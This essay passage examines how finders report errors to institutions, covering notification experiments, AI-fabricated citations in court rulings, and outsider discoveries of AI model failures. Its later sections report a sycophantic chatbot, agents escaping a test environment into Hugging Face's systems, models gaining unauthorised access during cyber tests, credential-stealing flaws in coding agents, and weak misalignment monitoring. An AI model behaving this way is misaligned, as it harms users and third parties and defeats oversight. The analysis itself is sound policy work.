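Mentioning the law and fines made more difference than who sent the message or whether it was a letter or an email. By the end of the experiment, 76.3 percent of owners who got letters from the law group mentioning fines had fixed the problem, the highest rate of any group. The lowest rate was 33.9 percent, among owners who got emails from computer scientists about privacy. The law group could not fine anyone, but its letters reminded owners that somebody else could. A disclosure deadline works similarly, by creating bad consequences for inaction.

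The evidence on whether the sender matters is mixed. *Best Practices for Notification Studies for Security and Privacy Issues* (2021) cites one study in which the sender mattered considerably and three in which it mattered little. The advantage of letters over email has more support, since *Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day* (2021) reports a randomised comparison on actual security vulnerabilities. Postage for the German letters cost about €5,000, a large expense for a mass campaign but not a concern for a finder notifying one company.

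Results on reminders conflict. Li and colleagues sent a second email to a randomly chosen group of inactive contacts, and the email made no difference. In Germany, the share of notified owners who had fixed the problem rose from 41.2 percent before the reminder to 56.6 percent a month after it. But every inactive owner whose first message had arrived was due a reminder, so some of the later repairs may have been slow responses to the first message.

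The high German figures probably do not apply to problems that are harder to fix. The owners could comply by changing one setting, and 36 percent of those who complied removed Google's tool. Many also knew that competitors could send them a formal warning and charge them for it. However, only 3.5 percent of the corrected sites had the problem again seven months after the experiment.

A stronger measure is to cut off a vulnerable system until its owner repairs it. *Tell Me You Fixed It* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) studied this kind of quarantine, and according to Maass and colleagues, it worked better than email. An outside finder cannot cut off a court or an AI company the way an internet provider can cut off a customer.

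### Private notice compared with public naming

Almost all of these experiments compare private notice with no notice, or one private notice with another. They show that private notice can work, but not whether a public report would have worked better. Li and colleagues considered the idea of threatening to name owners who did not act, but expected most researchers to find it unpalatable.

Two experiments on spam named organisations. He, Lee and colleagues (2016), in *How Would Information Disclosure Influence Organizations’ Outbound Spam Volume?*, prepared security reports on 7,919 American organisations, based on how much spam each one sent compared with others in its industry. They shared the reports privately with some organisations and publicly for others. Sending a report and publicising it significantly reduced spam from organisations that had initially sent a lot.

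*Information Disclosure and Security Policy Design* (Choi, He and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar experiment on 1,262 organisations in Asia. Half a year of emails, together with a public ranking, reduced outgoing spam but had no significant effect on how often organisations hosted phishing websites, which trick visitors into revealing passwords. Choi and colleagues think organisations had less incentive to deal with phishing, because a phishing site mostly harms outsiders, while spam often means that criminals control the organisation's own computers. A later analysis did find less phishing among firms that were not web hosts. Because the same organisations got both the emails and the public ranking, the experiment cannot separate the effect of publicity from that of private notice.

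The American result is therefore the best experimental evidence that publicly naming an institution can achieve more than notifying it privately, at least among the worst offenders. It applies most directly to flaws that nobody can exploit, because a ranking of spam volumes gives attackers little they can use.

Most recipients in these experiments ran flawed systems that somebody else had made, unlike many of the institutions that an AI finder would notify. The maker of a product can often do much more with one notice. Nine of the websites with previously unknown flaws shared a component from another supplier, and a single repair to it made all nine safe. An AI company that runs its own chatbot is in the supplier's position, so the low repair rates among thousands of website owners are weak evidence of how it would respond. Those rates are a better guide to how courts and hospitals that use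 another company's AI system would respond, because a notice there may reach someone who did not know the system was running, cannot change it, or assumes that the supplier will deal with it.

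## Cases of AI errors in court rulings

On July 23, 2025, two federal judges in different states withdrew rulings that contained invented quotations or facts. In each case a lawyer had objected the day before. Neither judge officially explained the errors until October, after a senator had publicly asked whether AI was involved.

### The CorMedix opinion in New Jersey

On June 30, Judge Julien Neals of the District of New Jersey refused to dismiss a lawsuit by shareholders who accused the drug company CorMedix of lying about one of its products. Andrew Lichtman, a lawyer for the company, wrote to him on July 22 with a list of errors in the opinion. According to the ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*, the opinion misstated the outcomes of three earlier cases, attributed quotations to decisions that did not contain them, and attributed statements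 to CorMedix that nobody had accused it of making.

The three misstated outcomes all helped the shareholders, because Neals had written that judges let similar lawsuits go ahead when they had dismissed them. But Lichtman did not ask him to reconsider the decision, and said only that he wanted to bring the errors to the court's attention. Neals withdrew the opinion the next day, with a docket entry stating that the court had entered it in error.

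Lawyers in another securities lawsuit may have noticed the errors first. The plaintiffs had cited the opinion to support their case, and the defendants' lawyers pointed out some of its errors. Damien Charlotin, a researcher who keeps a database of AI errors in legal cases, told The Washington Times (2025) that this was how the problem came to light. The opinion was on the docket for only 23 days, but litigants with no connection to CorMedix had already cited it.

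Neals issued a new opinion in late August and reached the same result, according to Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings*. In a footnote, he wrote that the court had "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion" and withdrawn it. He did not mention the invented quotations or AI. An anonymous source had told reporters that a temporary assistant had used an AI program, but the parties had no official account of what had gone wrong.

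### The restraining order in Mississippi

The other judge was Henry Wingate of the Southern District of Mississippi. A group of teachers, students, parents and organisations had challenged a state law that restricts diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools and universities. On July 20, Wingate issued a temporary restraining order that blocked the law while he considered a longer-lasting order.

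Much of Judge Henry Wingate's order in a state DEI case was fictitious. Arrington (2026), in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*, reports that the order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case and two defendants whom nobody had sued. It also attributed four phrases to the law that do not appear in it, and cited declarations from four people who may not exist. The order stated, without evidence, that three universities had already cancelled programmes because of the law.

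The state's lawyers pointed out the errors in a motion on July 22, which the challengers did not oppose. The next day Wingate replaced the order and removed the original from public view. The new version had a July 20 stamp, although he had signed it on July 22, according to the ABA Journal's *After second federal judge withdraws error-riddled ruling, litigants seek explanation*. On July 28 the state asked him to return the original to public view alongside the new version and explain how the errors occurred.

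Wingate refused on August 1. The ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations* reports his reasoning that a federal court may correct clerical mistakes and oversights on its own authority, and that neither side had asked him to lift or change the restraining order. He also held that he had no duty to preserve an order once he had corrected it, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray.

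In October, Wingate (2025) explained that by "clerical" he had meant a failure to check facts, not a mistake in the legal reasoning or the result. The distinction is hard to maintain here. A judge who blocks a law before trial needs evidence that it would otherwise do harm, and the cancelled university programmes and the four declarations looked like such evidence.

### Whether a faulty ruling should stay on the docket

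Both judges said they removed the faulty text so that nobody, including people without lawyers, would rely on it in a later case. Lawyers had already cited Neals's opinion elsewhere. But removing a ruling from the docket does not retrieve the copies people already have. According to the Mississippi motion, press articles had quoted the erroneous passages, and the confusion was hard to clear up once the original had disappeared.

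The state proposed that Wingate restore the original order, marked as superseded, so that readers would know not to cite it but could still compare the two versions. Wingate answered in October that this would be confusing. He added that no policy required him to mark an opinion as substantively altered, and that the docket recorded the replacement. The docket entry did not show what had changed, so readers could not tell from it whether he had corrected a date or deleted four witnesses.

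A court could leave a withdrawn ruling on the docket, stamp every page as withdrawn, and attach a list of the changes. Readers would then get the kind of information that customers get from a software advisory. This would take a clerk little time and would help a lawyer who had based an argument on the original version.

The missing text mattered again when the state appealed. The judges of the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit called themselves "lucky" that the state had attached a copy of the original order to a later motion. They could probably have obtained the order from the clerk's office, which had kept it in its records, but the public could not have read it without the state's copy.

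### What the senator's inquiry added

Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa, chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to both judges on October 6, 2025. He asked whether they or their staff had used generative AI and whether anyone had entered confidential case information into it, according to the committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*. He also asked them to put the original rulings back on the docket. The judges replied on October 20 and 21, and Grassley published their letters on October 23.

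Neals (2025) wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission. His chambers had a rule against this, but he had only communicated it orally. Wingate said that a law clerk in Mississippi had used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft the order from information on the public docket. Both judges said that their chambers had docketed an early draft by mistake, before the usual checks.

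Each letter contains the sentence "It was a draft that should have never been docketed" and other nearly identical passages. The judges therefore probably did not write them independently, so the agreement between their accounts is weak evidence that either is complete. The litigants still learned far more from the letters than they had from the docket. Both judges also announced changes. Neals put his ban in writing. Wingate now has a second law clerk review every draft, and his staff print each cited case from Westlaw, a legal database, and attach it to the final draft. Neither judge restored the original ruling.

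The judges withdrew their rulings in one day but took about 90 days to explain them. Most of that time had passed before Grassley wrote to them, and they replied within about two weeks of his letter. By then Wingate had rejected a formal request to explain, and both chambers had turned away or ignored reporters. In Law360's *Fed. Judges Unlikely To Face Discipline For Possible AI Use*, Christina Frohock, a law professor at the University of Miami, said that nobody could compel the judges to explain and that the truth might never come out. Grassley's inquiry is the most plausible reason they changed their minds.

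Most people who find AI errors cannot enlist the chairman of a Senate committee that oversees the courts. But Grassley was acting on press reports, and reporters could follow the story because the lawyers had raised the errors in public court filings. If the lawyers had telephoned the judges' chambers instead, both rulings might have been corrected just as quickly, but Grassley would probably never have heard of the errors.

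As part of the inquiry, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) also told Grassley that it had sent interim guidance on AI to all federal courts on July 31. The guidance recommends that staff independently verify everything an AI system produces and consider whether to disclose that they used one. It does not require disclosure, so a judge who follows it could still leave litigants unaware that AI helped draft a ruling against them.

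### A false citation that stayed in the corrected order

Wingate's corrected order still cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, a 1974 appeals court decision that does not exist. The news site Mississippi Today questioned the citation in July 2025, and The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, repeated the point on July 30. Two days later Wingate ruled that no further explanation was needed.

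His October letter does not mention *Cousins*. An early draft that skipped the usual checks could explain the errors in the first order, but not why the corrected version still cited an invented case. Printing every cited case from Westlaw, as his staff now do, would have exposed the error.

The citation was still in the restraining order when the Fifth Circuit ruled on October 22, 2026, 15 months after Mississippi Today had raised it. Wingate had no obligation to answer the newspaper, because a newspaper cannot file a motion. The parties could have filed one, but they had little reason to spend money on it because a preliminary injunction replaced the restraining order later in the summer of 2025.

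*5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the appeals court cancelled the injunction and ordered the district's chief judge to reassign the case, but did not sanction Wingate. The court did not decide whether the Mississippi law was constitutional, and it relied on Wingate's own account of what caused the errors. *Federal appeals court weighs Mississippi DEI ban* (Vance and Bose, 2026) reports that the court had told both sides in August to prepare to argue over a change of judge. The challengers' lawyer, Rob McDuff, replied that the errors were serious but that AI had not told Wingate to block the law.

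The challengers had not caused the errors, but they lost the injunction that protected them, and the state can enforce the law again while the case continues. The false citation was one reason, and the court also found that Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedent. The outcome illustrates a risk for anyone who finds errors in a ruling in their favour. Reporting the errors may help the other side, but the finder may still lose the ruling later if the errors are left in place.

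A new judge protects the people in this case, but future litigants before Wingate have to rely on the new checks in his chambers. The Fifth Circuit had taken a case from him once before, in 2016, because he was taking too long to rule on motions. The following year, its chief judge stopped assigning him new civil cases because of his backlog. Both measures were responses to delay, so they are little evidence of whether he will let AI errors through again.

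### Errors found on appeal

In New Jersey and Mississippi, the lawyers who objected had an interest in finding mistakes and knew the case well enough to recognise them. In Georgia, one side's lawyer introduced the mistakes, and they became known only when the case reached the state's supreme court.

Hannah Payne is serving a sentence of life plus 13 years for murder and other crimes. She asked for a new trial, and prosecutor Deborah Leslie opposed the request in a brief that cited nonexistent cases. Leslie also drafted a proposed order for the judge to sign, as lawyers commonly do. In 2025 the judge denied Payne a new trial in an order that adopted much of Leslie's draft, including the fabricated citations, as Reuters' *AI errors in murder case lead to discipline for Georgia prosecutor* (2026) reported.

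The Georgia Supreme Court heard Payne's appeal on March 18, 2026. When Chief Justice Nels Peterson asked about the nonexistent cases, Leslie said she was not aware of them, according to Law & Crime. Two days later the court listed nine faulty citations and demanded an explanation. According to the ABA Journal's *Prosecutor suspended by state supreme court for artificial intelligence use*, Leslie then admitted using AI to draft the order and her briefs without checking the results, and identified 12 more citations that did not support her arguments.

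On May 5 the justices threw out the order, 48 days after the hearing. They barred Leslie from appearing before them for six months and urged trial judges to remember that a lawyer may have used AI to write a proposed order. Reuters reported no action against the judge who had signed the order.

The justices also granted a request from Payne's lawyers for all written communications between the prosecutors and the trial judge about the proposed order, including any apology, according to the text of the decision on FindLaw. If the prosecutors did apologize to the judge, that was a kind of private notice, because it went to the person who could correct the order but not to Payne, who was in prison because of the case.

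This decision sent Payne's case back to the trial judge, who has to write a new order without fictitious citations. It did not rule on whether she deserves a new trial. Her lawyer, Andrew Fleischman, said that the state's misconduct was now delaying her appeal. Checking the citations in 2025 would have avoided this delay and taken far less time than the appeal did.

The California Court of Appeal dealt with another such case, *H. C. v. Contreras*, that same month. Appeals are a slow way to find invented citations, and they miss the many rulings that nobody appeals. A tenant who loses her case without a lawyer may accept the ruling because it looks well researched.

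### Whether the judges faced discipline

Neither Neals nor Wingate is publicly known to have faced a misconduct complaint over these rulings, but someone may have filed one, since an order dismissing it would probably not name the judge. For example, Chief Judge Murguia identified the accused only as a district judge in *In re Complaint of Judicial Misconduct*. Neals and Wingate could also have cited their new procedures as voluntary correction, which might have been enough to close a complaint.

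Bruce Green, who teaches legal ethics at Fordham University, told Law360 that a judge who cites nonexistent decisions fails to work with the competence and diligence that the rules of judicial conduct require. But he thought a federal judge was "highly unlikely" to be punished for a single instance, and that public embarrassment would be enough to teach the lesson. He thought state judges were more likely to face consequences. If he is right, the judge in Payne's case was at greater risk than Neals or Wingate, though any complaint against that judge could also be confidential.

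The law firm Joseph Hollander likewise sees little prospect of sanctions for judges and says the courts rely on public embarrassment and published advice. It adds that courts almost always withdraw or quickly reverse a ruling once somebody discovers an invented citation in it. The *Cousins* citation is an exception. Embarrassment depends on a public report, so it cannot replace discipline when a judge corrects an error privately.

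A New York bill of November 2026 would make citing fabricated legal authority a disciplinary matter. If such a rule applied to judges, the lawyer who found two invented citations would not have to show a habit and could prove her complaint by searching a legal database. But a judge who fears punishment for one mistake has more reason to correct it quietly and deny that AI was involved. Treating prompt and open correction more leniently would reduce that temptation.

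### A draft judgment and a mistaken suspicion

In England, judges often send a draft judgment in confidence to the parties' lawyers before publishing it, so they can point out mistakes. Mr Justice Sweeting, a High Court judge, circulated a draft this way. A complaint alleged that he had used AI. Investigators found no evidence of this, but he received a warning for delay.

Showing the parties a confidential draft is probably the quickest way to correct the kind of error that Neals and Wingate made. CorMedix's lawyers would have recognised statements the company had never made, and Mississippi's lawyers noticed within two days that the order listed the wrong parties. If they had seen drafts, the errors might never have reached the docket, the newspapers or another lawsuit. Private notice works best in this form because the people with most at stake can all check the text at the same time.

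Having lawyers correct draft rulings privately works less well when the affected party has no lawyer, or when neither side checks the citations. It also leaves the public unaware of how often judges circulate drafts containing invented material. An English court could reduce this problem by publishing a yearly count of the substantive errors that lawyers found in drafts, without naming the judges.

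The complaint against Sweeting shows why a finder should separate an error from its supposed cause. People misquoted cases long before chatbots existed, and a clumsy or inaccurate passage does not prove that a machine wrote it. Lichtman's letter to Neals listed the false quotations and misstated outcomes without mentioning AI, so it would have been accurate whether an intern, a chatbot or the judge had introduced the errors. The lawyer with the two invented citations can also describe them without naming a cause. She can ask the judge how they got into the order, but she should not say that AI put them there until she has evidence.

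### What a handful of known cases can show

The American cases differ in how the finder raised the error and in what followed.

| Error | Who raised it | Time until a court acted on it | What the litigants learned | Known consequence for the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neals's opinion | The company's lawyer | 1 day | That an intern had used AI, after three months | None |
| Wingate's first order | The state's lawyers | 1 day | That a clerk had used AI, after three months | Lost the case to another judge |
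| *Cousins* in Wingate's second order | Mississippi Today | 15 months | No specific explanation | Lost the case to another judge |
| The order against Payne | The Georgia Supreme Court | 48 days | That the prosecutor had used AI | None |

The lawyers got much faster results than the newspaper, but the errors they reported were also harder to ignore. An order that lists the wrong plaintiffs needs immediate correction, while one false citation among many may not affect the result. The comparison suggests that a finder who wants a ruling corrected should, if possible, get somebody to file a formal request, though it does not prove that a motion always works better than a press report.

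All of these American cases involved some public notice. The lawyers filed their objections on public dockets, and the Georgia justices raised the errors in an open hearing. A judge who learned of an error through a private telephone call would not appear in the table, whether the judge promptly corrected the order or ignored the call, so the known cases cannot show which happens more often.

Charlotin's database has the same limitation. In August 2025 it contained nearly 250 cases, only four of which involved rulings by judges. Charlotin knew of others in Latin America but had not been able to track them down. Judges may make fewer such errors than lawyers, but they also write fewer documents, and lawyers risk more by accusing a judge than by accusing an opponent. Official records do not show whether judges make fewer errors either, since the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts told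 Grassley that it did not systematically track even the cases in which judges had acted over AI use in lawyers' filings.

Researchers could get a better estimate by checking a random sample of rulings from public dockets instead of relying on complaints. They could check whether every cited case exists and have a person review any citations that can't be found. If one ruling in 1,000 contained an invented case, a sample of 3,000 would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one. The researchers could then notify a random half of the affected judges privately and the other half through a public filing, and compare how many in each group corrected the ruling and told the parties. This comparison would need a far larger sample, since 3,000 rulings would yield only about three errors.

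## Cases of dangerous model behaviour found by outsiders

When outsiders found dangerous behaviour in AI models, how quickly the companies acted and how much they told the public afterwards depended a good deal on who found it.

### Users who complained about a flattering chatbot

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them whether or not they were right. That weekend, people posted screenshots in which it praised absurd business plans and congratulated a user who said they had stopped taking medication.

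OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged the problem publicly on Sunday, April 27. Late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI published a short explanation on April 29 and a longer one on May 2.

In its longer explanation, OpenAI said that some of its own testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company had no specific test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and users in a trial seemed to like the update, so it went ahead. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision. The testers' private warning came before the screenshots, but it was easier to dismiss because it was a vague impression that conflicted with favourable results.

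Publicity suited this flaw for two other reasons. One flattering answer proves little, and a support desk receiving the screenshots one at a time might have treated each as an oddity, but in public, users could see that others were getting the same kind of answer. Attackers could also do little with the information, and the worked example with invented numbers favoured publication in that situation.

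OpenAI was also watching usage data and internal signals that weekend, so the complaints may not have been the only reason for the withdrawal. Public complaints work best when the behaviour looks alarming or ridiculous in a screenshot. Advice to double a dose of blood thinner looks ordinary, and most people would scroll past it.

### Researchers who received a bounty and no advisory

Vendors handled some flaws in AI agents much more quietly. Agents are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The security researcher Aonan Guan, working with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, found flaws in coding agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. An attacker could have used the flaws to steal credentials from a software project.

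Guan reported the flaw in Anthropic's agent in October 2025, and the next month Anthropic paid a $100 bug bounty, a reward for a private report. GitHub at first treated its flaw as a known issue but paid $500 in March 2026. Google paid $1,337. When the researchers published their account in April 2026, none of the three companies had issued a public advisory or obtained a CVE number for its flaw.

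Private notice was the right way to start, because criminals could have used the flaws, but the secrecy afterwards is harder to defend. These agents ran inside customers' projects, and Guan told The Register that without an advisory, customers with older versions might never learn that they were vulnerable or under attack. A customer who did not know about the flaws would also have no reason to replace credentials that attackers might already have stolen.

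An advisory can describe a partial repair and recommend precautions. The vendors may have issued none because they thought it would be misleading to imply a complete repair, since flaws of this type are hard to eliminate from AI agents. Without an advisory, the public learned of the flaws only because the researchers decided to publish, six months after their first report. A bounty of $100 gives a finder little reason to do the extra work of publishing, and a finder who cared mainly about the money would have stopped once the company paid.

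### A government auditor and a one-day fix

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI systems, got a faster response. In 2025 it found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use a web browser on a person's behalf. In some circumstances, an attacker could have used them to take control of the computer systems available to the agent during a session and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI's demonstration of the attack worked about half the time.

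CAISI reported the flaws privately to OpenAI, which fixed them within one business day and then described them publicly on September 12, 2025. This was coordinated disclosure, and OpenAI acted far faster than most of the website owners in the notification experiments.

Three advantages probably helped CAISI. It already had a working relationship with OpenAI, so its report did not get lost or look like fraud. It could demonstrate the attack, so there was little to dispute. OpenAI ran the product itself and did not have to wait for customers to install a fix. The man with the blood-thinner advice would have only the last of these.

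### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed Anthropic's overall argument that its models posed little risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic had published this argument in its second Risk Report on August 14, 2026. The public version was 186 pages long and raised the company's estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

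On October 20, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes tentatively agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

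The reviewers had read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples that the company left out of the public one. Those examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who relied on the public version would therefore have judged the monitoring too favourably, and they had no warning of this for 67 days.

Even after METR's review, readers knew only that the missing examples were unfavourable. They could not tell whether the monitoring had missed a few minor incidents or something much worse. They also could not judge whether the details would have helped anyone evade the monitoring, which would be a good reason to withhold them. METR named the company but could not show the public what it had seen, whereas California's summaries of private discipline describe the conduct without naming who was disciplined.

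Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review or redact any part of it, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments, and their conclusions, including their criticism of the monitoring, stayed the same. An unused veto can still affect a review, because reviewers may soften their wording to avoid it. There is no sign that METR did so, but an outsider would be unlikely to know if it had.

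On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had begun to give six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk assessors have, and that it could not veto the publication of METR's risk analysis (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). METR's October review came before this arrangement and relied only on the internal report.

METR's next assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), appeared on November 5 and examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR had more access than before, but this did not lead to more openness.

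| | Review of the risk report | Assessment of AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Published | October 20, 2026 | November 5, 2026 |
| Evidence METR used | Anthropic's internal report | Extensive internal access |
| Anthropic's right to redact | Any part of the review | Any non-public information |
| What Anthropic redacted | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, state that Anthropic had made redactions, and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss. That is much better than leaving evidence out without saying so, because readers know where they have to take METR's word. But the two assessments suggest that an auditor who sees more of a company's secrets can reach a better-informed judgement while showing the public less of the evidence for it.

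Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions was that the information could help other AI developers move faster, which differs from the usual reasons for secrecy about judges or software. This could be a safety concern, if faster competitors would take more risks, but a company protecting its commercial position would say the same thing. Readers cannot tell which motive applies without seeing the evidence, but a neutral body with access to the redacted and unredacted versions could at least check whether the redactions went further than necessary.

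### Failures that audits caused or uncovered

On August 4, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published a report on its tests of how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could hack a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic published this assessment on October 23, 80 days after AISI's report and on the same day as an independent analysis.

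AISI had deliberately connected the tests to the internet, as it usually did at the time, and the model ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally available models. AISI has since stopped enabling internet access as standard. Because part of the correction was a change to its own practice, AISI was both a finder and one of the responsible institutions. An auditor in this position has a reason to keep quiet that an ordinary finder lacks, which makes AISI's decision to publish more impressive.

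A company can also discover failures while preparing material for an auditor. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, it noticed that the search had missed a set of tests with internet access. That set contained a fourth incident, from January.

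Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 9, 2026) reports that the company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, over 3,000 times as many as before. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an automated first pass had flagged. The search found the same four incidents again but no others as serious. By then, Anthropic had notified everyone affected.

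The owners of the system in the January incident learned about it at least seven months late, and might have waited longer if METR had not asked for transcripts. They could realistically have notified Anthropic only if they had noticed the intrusion and traced it to a Claude model. Because the search used Claude to look for misconduct by Claude, its reassuring result would be more convincing if outsiders checked a sample.

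### Rivals that tested each other

In early summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to run their own safety tests on each other's publicly available models. They ran the tests in June and early July, and both published their results on August 27. Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies relaxed some safeguards for the tests because filters outside the model would have made it harder to see how the model itself behaved.

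Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, were overall at least as well aligned as its own models. It was more worried about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which were more willing to cooperate with testers posing as people planning serious harm. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy. OpenAI's withdrawal of the GPT-4o update two months earlier had removed an extreme form of sycophancy, but milder forms remained in both companies' products.

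OpenAI found that when a developer and a user gave conflicting instructions, the Claude models were good at following the right ones. They did worse than o3 and o4-mini in tests of whether a user could talk a model out of its safety rules. In tests of factual accuracy, they refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions, so they made few false statements but were often unhelpful. OpenAI's models answered more questions and made more mistakes.

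A rival has the skill to find problems that users would miss, but it also has a commercial reason to publicise them, which would normally make its findings suspect. The exchange reduced this problem because each company tested the other's models, and Anthropic's favourable results for o3 are more credible because they came from a competitor. But mutual testing can also encourage restraint, since a company that publishes a harsh report can expect one in return. The published results contained enough criticism to show that any restraint was incomplete.

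No neutral party chose the tests or checked the results. Each company used tests it had developed itself and knew its own models better, so the scores do not support a fair ranking. Because the safeguards were relaxed, the results also do not show how often an ordinary user would have received dangerous help. The joint publication date was not a disclosure deadline, since neither company undertook to correct a particular behaviour by then. OpenAI had already released a new model, GPT-5, before the results came out.

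The most important omission was the companies' unreleased models. A year later, an internal OpenAI research model did most of the damage in the intrusion at Hugging Face. An exchange limited to public models would not have covered that model.

Access also depended on the rival's permission. In early August 2025, before the results appeared, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude over an alleged breach of its terms of service, but said it would still allow access for safety evaluations. Another company could refuse that access too. A competitor that found a dangerous flaw through an ordinary account might also hesitate to report it if doing so revealed that it had broken the terms of service.

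### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, but did not know whose agents they were.

The following dates come mainly from OpenAI's technical report of August 26 and its summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

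| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents using the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face publishes an account of the intrusion |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion affected its data |
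| July 19 | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate agents on its own network |
| July 20 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face again, and they connect the two investigations |
| July 21 | OpenAI publicly accepts responsibility |

Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but that the company did not know which model was involved. It said the model could have been a commercial one whose restrictions someone had broken or a freely available one without restrictions. The company had reported the attack to law enforcement. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wrote that the company had suspected a leading AI laboratory because the agent was so sophisticated (Fox Business, *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*).

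A suspicion of that kind is not enough for a victim to know whom to notify. Hugging Face could have written to every major laboratory, but a laboratory unaware of what its own agents were doing would probably have replied that it knew nothing. OpenAI was in that position on July 17, when the two companies were in contact about the intrusion and neither knew that OpenAI had caused it.

The public report helped by prompting OpenAI's enquiry of July 17 and by making OpenAI's investigators aware of an intrusion at Hugging Face before they found stolen Hugging Face credentials on July 20. When they asked about the credentials, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. According to OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face also said it had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. But publicity alone did not identify the agents. OpenAI connected them to the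 intrusion only after an alert about its own network, which it did not at first link to Hugging Face.

Hugging Face's public account did not include technical clues such as server names. If Hugging Face had the server's name on July 16, sharing it could have saved several days. Publishing it might have been unfair, because attackers often work through other people's machines. Sending it privately to OpenAI, directly or through a coordinator, would have avoided a public accusation and given OpenAI's engineers something specific to look for.

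The delay mattered even though Hugging Face had already contained the intrusion on its own systems. On July 19, agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research network. They could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI began stopping the tests after that day's alert, so it might have prevented this access if it had recognised its agents on July 16 or 17. It had also missed earlier opportunities that did not depend on an outsider, including in late May and on June 27.

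### What OpenAI disputed and what it added later

OpenAI (2026) accepted responsibility in a statement on July 21 and wrote that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally, but did not say when. Three days later, citing people familiar with the investigation, Reuters reported in *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) that the company had failed to notice the activity for days. According to the report, OpenAI realised that its agent was responsible only after Hugging Face had published, and the companies first communicated on or around July 20. Hugging Face had already called the FBI by the time OpenAI alerted it.

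An OpenAI spokeswoman told Reuters that its reporting contained "several inaccuracies" but did not respond when asked to describe them. OpenAI's technical report later differed from the Reuters account on at least one point, dating the first contact to July 17. But that contact was a customer's enquiry, and the companies did not discuss OpenAI's involvement until July 20. The technical report also dated the agents' first access to the internet to July 8, while Reuters had dated the attempted escape to around July 9. It supported Reuters on the main points, which were the dates of the intrusion and the late recognition. OpenAI may have had other errors in mind, but readers cannot correct them without details.

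Fortune (2026) reported on July 24 that AI executives were demanding details, and OpenAI promised a technical report without giving a date. On July 27, *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Hugging Face had asked OpenAI for complete records of the agents' actions and $100 million worth of computing power. OpenAI had agreed to neither. Late that month, Hugging Face published a 23-page analysis of the attack, to which OpenAI contributed, while OpenAI's own update was seven bullet points, according to Fortune (2026).

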